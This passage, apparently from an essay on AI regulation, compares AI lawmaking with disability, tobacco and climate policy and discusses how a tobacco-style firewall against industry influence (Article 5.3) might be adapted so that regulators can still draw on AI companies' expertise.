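AI also changes faster than any of those three subjects. Disability groups could wait seven years after the 1999 rulings for a Republican sponsor because diabetes and epilepsy had not changed in the meantime. In the year between the veto of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53, reasoning models arrived and changed what California's legislators were worried about.

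The climate campaigner Bill McKibben argued in Grist's *Beyond baby steps* that partial reform helped in health care but may not help with climate change, because a small step taken late no longer does enough. Safety advocates could say the same about a weak AI law if a catastrophe might come before anyone strengthens it. But Illinois added outside audits only eight months after California passed a law without them, far less time than it took to repair the ADA.

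The other difference is who has the expertise. Researchers could link smoking to cancer without the tobacco companies' help, although it took lawsuits to reveal what the companies knew about nicotine. Disabled people were experts on their own lives, and climate scientists mostly work for universities and governments. But the most powerful AI models belong to a few companies, which employ many of the people who understand them best. A regulator who refused to talk to those companies would know much less about the risks.

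An AI version of Article 5.3 would therefore have to allow a lot of contact. It could, for example, let officials question developers and test their models, but exclude the companies when an agency decides on the rules. It would also have to cover legislators, since tobacco companies that failed to stop a health ministry have often turned to parliament instead.
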